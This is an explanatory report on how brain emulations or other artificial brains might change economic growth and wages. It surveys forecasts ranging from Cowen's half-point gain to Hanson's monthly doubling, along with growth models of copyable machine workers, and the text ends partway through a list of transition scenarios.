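# How much brain emulation or artificial brains would change the economy and society

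## What an artificial brain is and how to measure a transformed economy

An artificial brain is any machine that performs the range of tasks a human brain performs, whether or not it copies a brain. One possible route is brain emulation, which is software that copies the structure and working of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. No one has emulated a human brain, and serious progress so far has been limited to small animals such as worms and flies. AI systems already do some of the brain's tasks without emulating one. Since at least the 1990s, economists and forecasters have tried to work out what would happen to output, wages and ordinary life if machines could do all of them. Some expect such machines to be another useful invention, on a par with the internal combustion engine, while others expect the economy to double in months.

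Much of that gap is real disagreement about economics, but some of it comes from people using the same name for different machines and "transformative" for changes of very different sizes.

### Emulations, brain-like machines and other AI

Emulation has the most exact meaning of the terms in use. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) described it as scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. They distinguished this from simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results, whereas emulation also reproduces the internal chain of causes behind them, at some chosen level of detail.

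*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model that has learned from one person's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions quite well. But a diary contains far less information than its writer's brain, so if someone asked about a childhood memory the diary didn't mention, the model would most likely make one up. An emulation of the diarist would either recall the event or report that it had no memory of it.

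According to Sandberg and Bostrom, the builders of a brain emulation would need an inventory of the brain's parts, the rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, and a broad understanding of low-level processes, but they would not need to know how these produce intelligence. If that is right, engineers could have a working emulation, and run as many copies as they could afford, long before they knew how to improve its design.

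Neuromorphic computers use some of the brain's principles but are not artificial brains. *Neuromorphic computing at scale* (Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues, 2025) describes neuromorphic computing as a brain-inspired approach to hardware and algorithms, often for uses where size, weight and power are limited. The designers borrow principles from neuroscience without copying any individual's brain, and a neuromorphic chip in a sensor does nothing close to the full range of human tasks. The economic interest of such chips is mostly that they could lower costs by running the same network on less power. That benefit is still partly a hope, because the field must scale up to compete with current computing methods, according to an account of the review from the University of Texas at San Antonio (UTSA, 2025).

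Most AI is not designed to imitate the brain closely. Dennis Bray, a Cambridge physiologist, pointed out in 2011 that engineers design intelligent machines for efficiency, and that the best engineering solution is rarely the one that evolved. In *Brain vs. Machine*, he judged the resemblance to be superficial even where programmers borrow from nature, as with neural networks. An artificial brain of this sort would probably excel at some tasks years before it was competent at others, whereas a successful emulation of a skilled adult would have all of that person's abilities at once.

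### What the machine can do and what it costs

For most economic purposes these differences matter less than one might expect. A firm that needs its accounts audited cares whether the audit is right and what it costs. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, makes this the basis of a definition. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, writes the amount of any type of work ω that gets done as

$$X(\omega) = L(\omega) + \frac{Q(\omega)}{\alpha(\omega)}$$

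Here L is the human labour and Q the computing power that go into the work, and α is the computing power needed to replicate one unit of human work. If α is infinite, no machine can do the job. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), on this definition, is the state of knowledge in which α is finite for every type of work that people now do. The formula does not include neurons, scans or training methods, so the only difference in it between an emulation and a language model that audit equally well is their α.

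A finite α is a fairly weak condition, as Restrepo emphasises, because a task can be feasible for machines and still not worth giving to them. Suppose replicating an hour of a lawyer's work takes $200 of computing and the lawyer charges $100. The firm would keep the lawyer. If the computing cost falls to $10, the firm has a strong reason to switch, even though the machine can do nothing new.

Restrepo treats the "human touch" the same way. A machine therapist may need much more computing to make up for not being human, which makes α high but finite. This seems like the most contestable step in the definition, because some clients may want their therapist to be human, and no amount of computing can provide that.

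Sandberg and Bostrom reached a similar conclusion from neuroscience. They rank success criteria for emulation, starting with a mere list of the brain's parts. The criterion that matters most for the economy is "social role-fit", which an emulation meets if, for example, it can perform all the tasks of some normally human job. Being conscious and being the same person as the original are separate criteria, and in their view no strong metaphysical assumptions are needed for an emulation to meet the job criterion. Consciousness would matter enormously for how people ought to treat emulations, but it would not change an employer's costs unless the law made it do so.

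The inner workings still matter because they help determine a machine's abilities and running cost. An emulation, for example, has to compute a lot of biological detail that another design might skip, which raises its α. Once economists know the abilities and running cost, they can mostly ignore the mechanism.

### Level effects and growth effects

The usual measure of an economy's size is gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what it produces in a year. If output grows at a rate g per year, its doubling time in years is

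$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

Output doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth and in about 12 years at 6%. An economy that doubled every month would be 4,096 times as large after a year, an increase that takes roughly 280 years at 3%.

A new technology can raise output in two ways. A level effect raises output once and permanently, after which growth continues at the old rate. A growth effect is a lasting increase in the growth rate. The table compares a one-off gain of 20% with a lasting rise in growth from 3% to 6% a year, for an economy that starts at 100.

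| | Now | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new technology: 3% growth | 100 | 134 | 209 | 438 |
| Level effect: 20% gain, then 3% growth | 120 | 161 | 251 | 526 |
| Growth effect: 6% growth | 100 | 179 | 429 | 1,842 |

The economy with the level effect is larger than the one with the growth effect for about the first six years. By year 50, the economy with the growth effect is three and a half times as large as the other.

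Level and growth effects are hard to tell apart early on, because a level effect rarely happens all at once. If the 20% gain took ten years to spread through the economy, growth would run at about 4.9% for that decade and then drop back to 3%. In year five, this would look like a growth effect. A few years of fast growth after artificial brains arrive would therefore be fairly weak evidence about which forecast was right.

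The historical record is similarly ambiguous. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) notes that output per head in industrial countries has grown at a roughly constant rate over the long run, and estimates that technology has raised labour productivity in the developed world by about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution. Electricity, the combustion engine and the computer all arrived during that period. One natural reading is that each had a large level effect, and that a long series of such effects produced the steady 2%. Growth might well have slowed without them, so a technology with only a level effect can still be very important. The Industrial Revolution was different in kind, since the growth rate of the world economy clearly rose with it.

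### How large a change counts as transformative

Economists call inventions like electricity general-purpose technologies. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), in *General Purpose Technologies*, defined them by three features: many sectors use them, they have the potential to keep improving, and they have "innovational complementarities," meaning that improving the technology makes invention more worthwhile in the sectors that use it. Cheap, reliable electric power, for instance, raises the payoff to inventing electrical devices. A general-purpose technology need not be a machine. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists the factory system and the discipline of chemical engineering among its examples.

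An artificial brain at a reasonable price would almost certainly count as transforming the economy. But people can agree on that and still expect very different effects, from one the size of the combustion engine's to an economy that doubles every month.

A scale that does separate them comes from Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, begin with change that is "practically irreversible", meaning that no motivated group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. They then ask how much of life the change touches and how extreme it is, and arrive at these levels:

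- *Narrowly transformative* AI irreversibly changes one domain. Their historical example is the effect of nuclear weapons on warfare.
- *Transformative* AI changes most important aspects of life and society, and a general rise in productivity is one sign of it. Their examples are electricity and the internal combustion engine.
- *Radically transformative* AI also brings extreme change in the measures of human progress and well-being, or reverses trends that people had thought irreversible. The comparison is with the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

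So a forecaster who compares the artificial brain to the combustion engine is putting it on the middle level, which is already a big claim. The dispute is over whether it belongs there or on the top level. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no clear evidence that any single technology has produced top-level change alone. Clusters of technologies seem to have done it, perhaps together with other social factors. They add that AI may be better understood as a method that yields a cluster of technologies, which would weaken this objection to putting the artificial brain on the top level.

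Their vocabulary is not standard. Many writers reserve "transformative" for the top level, following a 2016 definition by Holden Karnofsky that requires a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. From here on, this report uses the word in that sense.

The expert survey *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) instead set the threshold at AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work. Trammell and Korinek ask whether AI makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. AI could meet the survey's threshold without raising the long-run growth rate. Suppose machines took over exactly half of all work at negligible cost, the displaced people all moved into the other half, and every product needed both halves in fixed proportions. Output would double, which is about 23 years of growth at 3%, and then continue growing at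 the old rate. The share of work replaced is a reasonable measure of how disruptive the machines are for workers, but it is a poor guide to growth unless one also knows what happens to the remaining work.

Even carefully compiled growth figures miss some social change. *Why traditional economic measures miss billions in value*, from UNSW BusinessThink, explains that free services enter the accounts at a price of zero. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, argue that official data also poorly reflect how AI changes service quality and the organisation of work. A change like the one nuclear weapons made to relations between great powers could barely affect GDP.

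### Doubting the machine and doubting its effects

People often fail to separate two doubts about artificial brains: whether anyone will manage to build one, and whether it would change much if they did. The second doubt is the subject here. The first depends on evidence from neuroscience and engineering and the second on evidence from economics and history, and holding one gives little reason to hold the other. Someone could consistently think that brain emulation is a century away but would then remake the economy within a few years, or that artificial brains will arrive soon but add only half a percentage point to growth.

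Bray had the first doubt but not the second. He thought science was still in the "dark ages" in reproducing a working human brain, and he found it absurd to represent a synapse, with its many hundred kinds of protein, by a single line of code. Yet he expected machines to match human performance in any specified intellectual task within a decade, and he accepted that the failure to copy the brain might not matter. His objection is an argument against emulation, but not against artificial brains in general, let alone against their having large effects.

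Researchers have often studied feasibility and consequences separately. The 2007 Oxford workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's report set aside social and economic consequences to concentrate on whether emulation was possible. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* describes a September 2025 conference at Stanford whose organisers asked economists to "suspend disbelief", assume that AI at or beyond the level of the best human minds exists, and think through what follows for their own area of economics.

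The two doubts are not completely separate, because both involve cost. If the first working emulation needed a billion-dollar computer to do one clerk's job, it would show that emulation is possible but would barely change the economy. How hard the machine is to build and run therefore affects the size of its effects only through the price of the work it does.

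## Forecasts, from a modest gain to an economy that doubles every month

### Caplan and Hanson on emulated workers

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, doubts that brain emulation would change growth very much. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, a 2016 review on the blog Bet On It, he assumed for the sake of argument that the technology works and wrote that he would still be "amazed" if emulations doubled the world economy's annual growth rate. If the world grows at about 3% a year, his forecast is below 6%, and output would take at least 12 years to double.

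Caplan was reviewing *The Age of Em*, a book by Robin Hanson, a fellow economist at his university. "Em" is Hanson's word for an emulated person who works. Hanson expects an economy of ems to double about every month. He bases this partly on how fast machines could manufacture copies of themselves and partly on the size of past jumps in growth. Caplan's doubling time for the same technology is more than a hundred times longer.

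Caplan agrees with several parts of Hanson's scenario. In *Hanson's Predictions*, a follow-up that assesses five randomly chosen pages of the book, he accepted that firms could copy whole teams of productive ems and so quickly displace weaker firms, and that few humans could earn wages in competition with ems. He also found it reasonable that an em economy would grow "much faster" than today's, but he took "much faster" to mean a few extra percentage points a year.

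Caplan's reason is bottlenecks, meaning tasks or inputs that limit total output however plentiful everything else becomes. He argues that zoning rules alone could stop factories from spreading. Even the friendliest governments impose many regulatory hurdles, especially on technologies that threaten people already in power. Natural resources and good locations are scarce, and if ems do any crucial task badly, humans have to do it at human speed. In a shorter assessment, *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan made the much stronger claim that political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks will prevent the world economy from ever doubling in a year, let alone in a month.

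Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that someone could have used the same argument to rule out the jumps from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. Obstacles probably did delay both. Hanson expects regulation and other obstacles to delay the em economy too, but his forecast is mainly about what happens once someone has overcome them. A city or nation that did so might quickly come to dominate the world, which would be a strong reason to try.

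Neither side proves its case. Caplan names obstacles without estimating how much any of them would slow growth, and his list seems about as compatible with 20% growth as with 5%. His argument relies heavily on his starting assumption that almost all fantastic claims are false. Hanson calls this intuition, and suspects that in 1850 Caplan would have given manned flight very low odds. The assumption seems like a reasonable starting point, but weak support for a forecast of "never".

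Hanson's two historical jumps show that growth can speed up enormously, but not that ems would cause a third jump or how large it would be. The argument from competition is also partly circular, because clearing the obstacles lets a city dominate the world only if growth really is that fast once they are gone. The argument works better for obstacles such as zoning rules, which a government can abolish, than for a limited supply of copper, which it can't increase by changing the law.

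The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put a version of Hanson's point to Tyler Cowen, another George Mason economist. Patel asked what one should say, in retrospect, to a farmer in 2000 BC who heard that growth would one day rise 10-fold or 100-fold and objected that there would be bottlenecks. Cowen answered that he and the farmer would agree it would take a long time. The farmer would have been right about the delay, which lasted nearly 4,000 years. But Cowen's answer doesn't support Caplan's claim of "never".

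### What technologists expected in 2008 and 2017

In *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum asked a panel when computers would match the brain and how they would then change the world. Hanson repeated his book's forecast that output would grow, "perhaps doubling every month", because factories can make computers quickly. Humans would have to retire, but they would own most of the capital and get rich together. He expected this within a century or so if brain emulation succeeds, and in two to four centuries if it doesn't.

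Carver Mead, a Caltech engineer, said that people have greeted every advance in technology with predictions that it would end society as they knew it, and that it never has. He was answering a question about whether he had qualms, so his claim is mostly about harm and is only weak evidence against forecasts of fast growth. It is also slightly overstated, because industrial technology did end the farming societies of the 18th century as their members knew them, mostly to their descendants' benefit.

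The roboticist Rodney Brooks refused to make a forecast. He expected machines as intelligent and as conscious as humans to take well over 100 years, and thought nobody could sensibly predict their effect on a world that distant. He compared the task to reading Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers and trying to predict how computers would change the world over the next 70 or 80 years. His argument is a good reason for humility about Caplan's forecast as much as Hanson's, but it depends heavily on his date. If artificial brains arrived in 2035, they would enter a fairly familiar economy, and economists could at least say which inputs were likely to run short.

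An earlier panel, in IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008), discussed the idea that machines designing better machines will lead to runaway progress. Jeff Hawkins, who founded Palm Computing and later a company that models computer memory on the human neocortex, expected machines to become more intelligent than humans, perhaps quite quickly, but did not expect runaway progress. He argued that intelligence comes largely from experience and training, which a better design does not supply, and that exponential growth consumes exponentially growing amounts of matter, energy and time, which are always limited.

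Hawkins's point about resources concerned growth in intelligence, but it also applies to output. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. If energy use rose in step with output, it would equal all of that sunlight after about 13 doublings, which would take around 300 years at 3% annual growth and 13 months at Hanson's rate of one doubling a month. Physical limits would therefore probably end monthly doubling soon, unless output came to need far less energy or industry moved into space. But they would do little to stop it from starting, and after 13 doublings output would already have grown about 8,000-fold. Hanson expects the age of em to last only a year or two.

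Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for his work on digital currency, argued in 2011 that specialised machines would soundly beat any general intelligence in the market, because a modern economy divides labour so finely. Computers have taken over mental work in small pieces, such as arithmetic, accounting and typesetting, and each piece had its own period of exponential growth. Szabo allowed that specialised machines might speed up economic growth for a time, but he expected all such exponential growth to level off as it neared physical limits.

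If the specialisation claim is right, it counts against emulation but is hardly an argument against a large economic effect. Thousands of narrow machines that together did every human job more cheaply would affect output and wages much as a single general machine would. The claim also looks weaker now that single language models write software, translate and prove theorems.

### Cowen's half a percentage point

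Most recent forecasts are about AI in general, so they apply to artificial brains only to the extent that the forecaster has very capable AI in mind, as Cowen does. In Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI* (2023), he guessed that advanced AI would add between a quarter and half a percentage point to annual US growth. In *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow* (February 2025), he put it at half a point, which he called "very much a guess", and said that none of his views came from pessimism about AI models. In a keynote described in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), the forecast was still that growth would rise from about 2% to about 2.5%.

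An extra half a percentage point of annual growth would leave US income per person more than a quarter higher after 50 years. Starting from $80,000, it would reach about $275,000 with 2.5% growth, compared with about $215,000 with 2%.

Cowen's main reason is that other inputs become a tighter constraint as AI gets stronger. He gave *The Economist* a list of possible constraints, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), that included energy, regulation, data, sluggish institutions and human stupidity. He also points out that US growth was higher in the 1960s, even though the world now has many more potential researchers and innovators. This comparison is suggestive, but nobody knows how fast the US would have grown without the extra talent, which may have offset some other slowdown.

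The estimate has barely changed in three years, though AI improved greatly in that time. That is consistent with Cowen's theory that bottlenecks set the growth rate and better AI changes it only a little. It also makes the forecast hard to test by watching AI progress.

The failure of an earlier forecast of faster growth gives some support to forecasts of a modest gain. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* looks back at a 2001 essay by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which argued that accelerating technology would soon let the US economy grow by more than 3.5% a year. Growth has since averaged a little over 2%. This is evidence against inferring economic growth from progress in computing, but it is weaker evidence about machines that do all human work, because no such machines existed in those years.

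### What surveys find

Economists as a group make forecasts fairly close to Cowen's. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with an exceptional record of predicting events, and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The typical respondent expected US GDP to grow at about 2.5% a year up to 2030, slightly above the 2% or so in most official and private forecasts.

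One of the survey's conditional questions comes much closer to asking about artificial brains. Respondents had to suppose that by 2030 AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, at no more than the human cost and with human reliability. Economists gave this "rapid" scenario a 14% chance on average. The median growth forecasts for the US in that scenario were:

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 | 10th to 90th percentile, 2045–2049 |
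|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |
| AI experts | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |

When told to assume that machines outdo people at most work, the median economist forecasts growth one percentage point higher 20 years later. The economy would be about 25% larger in 2050 than in the same economists' ordinary forecast. Growth of 3.5% would be high for the US today but no higher than in some earlier decades.

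The economists' written reasons overlap a lot with Caplan's and Cowen's. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they cited the decades electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity, along with shortages of energy and chips, the time it takes to build data centres, trade wars and an ageing population. Some doubted double-digit growth because no developed economy has sustained it. Respondents with the highest forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh these obstacles.

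Karger and colleagues also found that most of the variation in experts' long-run forecasts came from disagreement about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from disagreement about how fast AI would improve. Uncertainty about the economic effect is the second of the two doubts about artificial brains, and it remains even among people who assume that such machines will exist.

The medians deserve only moderate weight. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and the final sample had 121. Some AI experts forecast growth well above 10%, which a median does not reflect. More importantly, nobody has experienced an economy like the one in the rapid scenario, so respondents were mostly reasoning from technologies that left plenty of work for humans.

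### From a tenth of a point to 30% a year

Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated in 2024 that realistic near-term adoption of AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points to annual growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra workers and equipment do not explain. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) translates this into world economic growth of 2.19% a year, up from a trend of 2.07%. Acemoglu's estimate is a poor guide to the effects of artificial brains, because it concerns AI that can do only some tasks, often unreliably.

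*Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a compendium by the economist Tom Cunningham, gives a larger gain. If generative AI made cognitive workers 30% more productive, and cognitive work accounts for 60% of the value the economy produces, output would rise by 18%. This one-time increase would add about 1.7 percentage points to annual growth if it took ten years to spread.

In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest links. Those links are the tasks that humans still do, because humans improve slowly. They delay AI's effect, but over decades machines may take over almost all of them, and growth could then exceed 5% a year, compared with a historical 2%. Jones took leave from Stanford in June 2026 to work for the AI company Anthropic, which first approached him after the article had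 reached the proof stage.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening. They still consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and think 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline. They advise first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years. Becoming twice as rich in that time requires growth of 4.7% a year, and becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6%. This question helps catch careless forecasts, but it relies on readers finding a tenfold gain absurd, and Hanson would reject that.

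They wrote in response to much higher forecasts from people in the AI industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested growth of 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote that annual growth could reach 30% or more in the coming decade. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to plan for economic doublings in the 2030s.

The table puts the main forecasts side by side. They cover different countries, periods and machines, so the comparison is rough.

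| Forecast | Machine assumed | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | AI that does some tasks | about 2.2% | 32 years |
| Cowen | Advanced AI | about 2.5% | 28 years |
| Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues | AI better than humans at most tasks | 3.5% | 20 years |
| Moll and Imas | Very capable AI, next 10–15 years | 4–5% | 14–18 years |
| Jones | AI that eventually does nearly all tasks | possibly above 5% | under 14 years |
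| Caplan | Brain emulation | below about 6% | over 12 years |
| Amodei | Very capable AI | 10–15% | 5–7 years |
| Aschenbrenner | AI far beyond human ability | 30% or more | under 3 years |
| Hanson | Brain emulation | about 400,000% | 1 month |

### A bet, and two forecasts of when

Moll has bet Patel and the philosopher Will MacAskill that US output per head will not rise by 15% in any single year through 2033. He pays $80,000 if he loses and collects $20,000 if he wins, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). The terms measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession would not count. At these odds, Patel's side breaks even on average if the chance of such a year is 20%.

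Hanson sides with Moll, even though his em forecast is the most extreme in the table. He expects AI to be transformative eventually, but in *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, where GPT stands for general-purpose technology, he predicts that today's AI will take decades to have a big economic effect, as steam, electricity and personal computers did. Much of the apparent disagreement between Hanson and the modest forecasters is therefore about what happens after 2040 or even after 2100, which a bet that ends in 2033 can't settle.

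Patel, by contrast, has shortened his timeline. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

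Ege Erdil, a researcher who debated the question on Patel's podcast later that month, expects a longer wait. He gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. But in a 2024 paper that Karger and colleagues summarise, he and Tamay Besiroglu gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly substitute for human labour.

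Both forecasts are about when the machine will arrive, and they should only slightly change anyone's view of how it would affect growth. Progress in mathematics is an especially poor guide to growth, because proving a theorem doesn't require building permits, raw materials or customers. Moll and Imas suspect that people in the AI industry see rapid change around them and extrapolate it to sectors where those things matter a lot.

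### The premises of the modest forecast

Anyone who assumes artificial brains will exist but still expects modest growth needs at least one of the following premises. Forecasters differ in which ones they use.

- Artificial brains stay expensive, so firms gain little by switching to them. Caplan and Cowen hardly use this premise, and Hanson rejects it, since he expects computers as capable as brains to be cheaper than brains.
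- Complements stay scarce. A complement is an input that becomes more valuable when another input is plentiful, as roads do when cars are cheap. Energy, land and the tasks that machines do badly could all play this part. Caplan, Cowen and Jones rely on this premise most.
- Research does not speed up much. More and better researchers may not help if good ideas are running out. In a comparison that Marginal Revolution reproduces, the economist Philippe Aghion and his coauthors wrote that AI might fix a problem with the fishermen without changing what is in the pond.
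- Firms adopt the machines slowly. This was the reason that surveyed economists gave most often, and it is Hanson's reason for expecting little from AI soon.
- Law or public opposition keeps the machines out of much of the economy. Caplan's zoning rules are an example, and so are licences that only a human can hold.

Some of these premises imply that the effect of artificial brains would be delayed, and others that it would be limited. Suppose artificial brains would eventually make output ten times as large as it would otherwise have been. If firms took ten years to adopt them fully, annual growth over that period would be about 26 percentage points higher. It would be nearly 5 points higher if adoption took 50 years, and a little over 2 if it took a century. Slow adoption can therefore make a very large effect look modest for a lifetime without reducing its eventual size, whereas a fixed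 shortage of some essential input could permanently prevent most of it.

The premises also affect one another. Very cheap machines would give firms more reason to adopt them and governments more reason to permit them, and better research might find substitutes for scarce inputs. But rapid change could also provoke opposition that stops it. Moll and Imas list five assumptions that must all hold for double-digit growth, including economy-wide automation and enough demand for the output. If each had a 70% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be about 17%. It could be far higher if success on one made the others more likely.

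## How workers that can be copied would change growth and wages

Forecasts of very fast growth mostly depend on factories being able to produce more artificial brains. A rich economy can build offices and power stations within a few years, but it can't manufacture workers. If machines could do everything workers do, this limit would disappear. Standard growth theory implies that output could then grow many times faster, even without other inventions.

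### Why capital alone cannot sustain growth

The usual starting point is the equation

$$Y = A\,K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$$

where Y is output, K is capital such as buildings and equipment, L is labour and A is the level of technology. Here α is capital's share of income, about 0.3, and has nothing to do with the α in Restrepo's definition of AGI. People invest part of what the economy produces, so K can grow quickly, while L grows only with the population.

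With α at 0.3, doubling the capital raises output by 23%. Doubling it again costs twice as much and adds only another 23%. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives the example of laptops. Distributing more of them around the world makes people more productive at first, but eventually nobody is left to use another one. In the standard model, long-run growth in income per person therefore comes entirely from improvements in A.

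Now suppose that labour is H + U, where H is the number of human workers and U the number of machines that can do the same jobs. Investors can expand capital (K) and U together. Once machines greatly outnumber people, doubling K and U nearly doubles output, so returns to investment stop diminishing and the larger output pays for a proportionally larger round of investment.

Davidson argues that a similar feedback sped up growth over thousands of years, until about 1880. More output meant more food, which meant more people, who produced more output and more ideas. Then birth rates in rich countries fell even as incomes rose, so more output made people richer without increasing their number, and growth settled at a roughly constant rate. Machine workers would restore the old feedback, and Davidson mentions in a note that whole-brain emulation might do so too.

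The historical evidence for this story is mixed. In five regions isolated from one another, the ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matches the ranking by population in 10,000 BC, as expected if more people produce more ideas. But five regions is a very small sample, and Eurasia may have had better plants and animals to domesticate. Most research on very long-run growth instead emphasises a single structural change around the Industrial Revolution. The argument about machine workers depends much more on the equation than on this reading of history.

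### A machine that pays for another machine

Suppose a machine worker costs $50,000 and earns $100,000 a year, and its owner spends half of the earnings on more machines. Each machine pays for one more every year, so the stock doubles annually. In general,

$$\text{annual growth of the stock} = \frac{s\,w}{c}$$

where s is the share of earnings that owners reinvest, w is what a machine earns in a year and c is its price. At this pace a million machines would become a billion in ten years.

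Earnings would fall from $100,000 as the workforce grows, because more workers would share the same buildings and equipment and each would add less to output. With α at 0.3, every doubling of the total workforce lowers earnings by about 19%. The table shows this for an economy with 160 million human workers and initially one million machines. Technology, the price of a machine and the stock of other capital all stay constant.

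| Year | Machines (millions) | Earnings per worker | Growth of machine stock over the next year | Output (start = 100) | Growth of output over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $100,000 | 100% | 100 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 31 | $95,000 | 95% | 113 | 11% |
| 8 | 215 | $78,000 | 78% | 181 | 29% |
| 10 | 648 | $62,000 | 62% | 309 | 32% |
| 13 | 2,408 | $44,000 | 44% | 695 | 27% |

Total output barely changes for several years, because machines that double in number every year are still a tiny part of the workforce. Output growth then rises above 10% in the sixth year. Falling earnings slow the growth in machine numbers a lot, but output is still about seven times its starting level after 13 years.

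Investors would probably keep other capital roughly constant at first, because a new machine worker returns 200% a year on its price. If each worker starts with about $424,000 of buildings and equipment, roughly the US average, adding more of those would return only about 10%. The two returns become equal in the fourteenth year, at about 82%. After that, investors profit from buying both, so the amount of equipment per worker stays constant and earnings stop falling at about $41,000. If owners keep reinvesting half of their income from capital, the economy then grows by about 41% a year for as long as the assumptions hold.

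Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, solved a similar model for the US economy. They call growth "explosive" when it exceeds 30% a year, and found that it does so if

$$c \le \$150{,}000 \times s^{10/7}$$

where s is now the share of total output that the economy saves. They estimated from the computing power of the brain and the price of chips that a machine worker might cost about $15,000. The economy would then have to save 20% of its output, which is similar to what Western countries have saved in the past. But if the brain does ten times as much computation, which is the higher end of the estimates they considered, the machine costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything. So this part of the argument is only as good as the cost estimate.

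They also assumed that machines wear out slowly. If 30% of the stock wore out each year, the required saving rate would double to 40%. The chips in their cost estimate last three years, so the higher figure seems more realistic. Delays of a few years between investing and having a working machine reduce the growth rate only slightly.

Demand might also limit growth, since machines don't need food or holidays. Growth would have to come from an enormous rise in income per human rather than from having more people. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this makes explosive growth harder, particularly if AI does not speed up research. They respond that in most countries, raising everyone to the living standard of the wealthiest residents would increase output by orders of magnitude without any new technology. This seems right for things like medical care and large houses, but not for things in limited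 supply, such as beachfront houses.

### Why machines might raise wages before lowering them

The owner of a machine worker will hire it out at any wage that covers its running costs and an adequate return on its price. Firms and investors therefore keep adding copies until the wage falls to about that level. A person who does exactly the same work can't charge more than it costs to hire a copy.

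Hanson (2001), in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, derived the wage at which this process stops:

$$w = (r + d)\,P$$

Here P is the price of a machine, r is the interest rate and d is the rate at which the price of new machines is falling. d matters because anyone who buys a machine today will soon compete with people who bought theirs for less. If a machine costs $50,000, interest is 5% and prices halve every two years, the wage is about $20,000 a year plus the cost of electricity, and the $20,000 falls to $10,000 after two years.

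This seems to conflict with two centuries in which machines mostly raised wages. Hanson's explanation is that machines can replace workers in one job and complement workers in all the others. While computers are expensive, they do only the few jobs in which they have the greatest advantage. Doing those jobs better makes the remaining jobs more valuable, and wages rise with output per person. As computers get cheaper, they take over more jobs. Eventually they do most of them, few jobs are left to become more valuable, and wages start to fall with the price of computers.

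If that price halves every two years, wages fall to about 3% of their earlier level in a decade. Output in the same model grows about 90-fold over that decade, so people who own enough of the capital could still become much richer. If people insist on having humans do some of the work, and such services keep a constant share of spending, human wages rise with the size of the economy again.

Machines could replace humans in most types of job quickly. In one of Hanson's examples, humans' advantage over computers is three times as large in jobs that are fairly hard to automate (the 75th percentile) as in jobs that are fairly easy (the 25th). If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows 22% a year, the share of job types done by machines rises from a quarter to three quarters in four years. A long history of rising wages is therefore weak evidence that wages would keep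 rising once machines could do most jobs.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, describe the same turn as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Automation pushes people into the tasks that machines can't yet do, which lowers wages. New capital makes those tasks more valuable, which raises them. They simulated four cases:

- If machines take over tasks at a steady pace and some always remain, output grows about 2% a year and wages rise indefinitely.
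- If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete.
- If it takes only five years, the collapse comes after about three.
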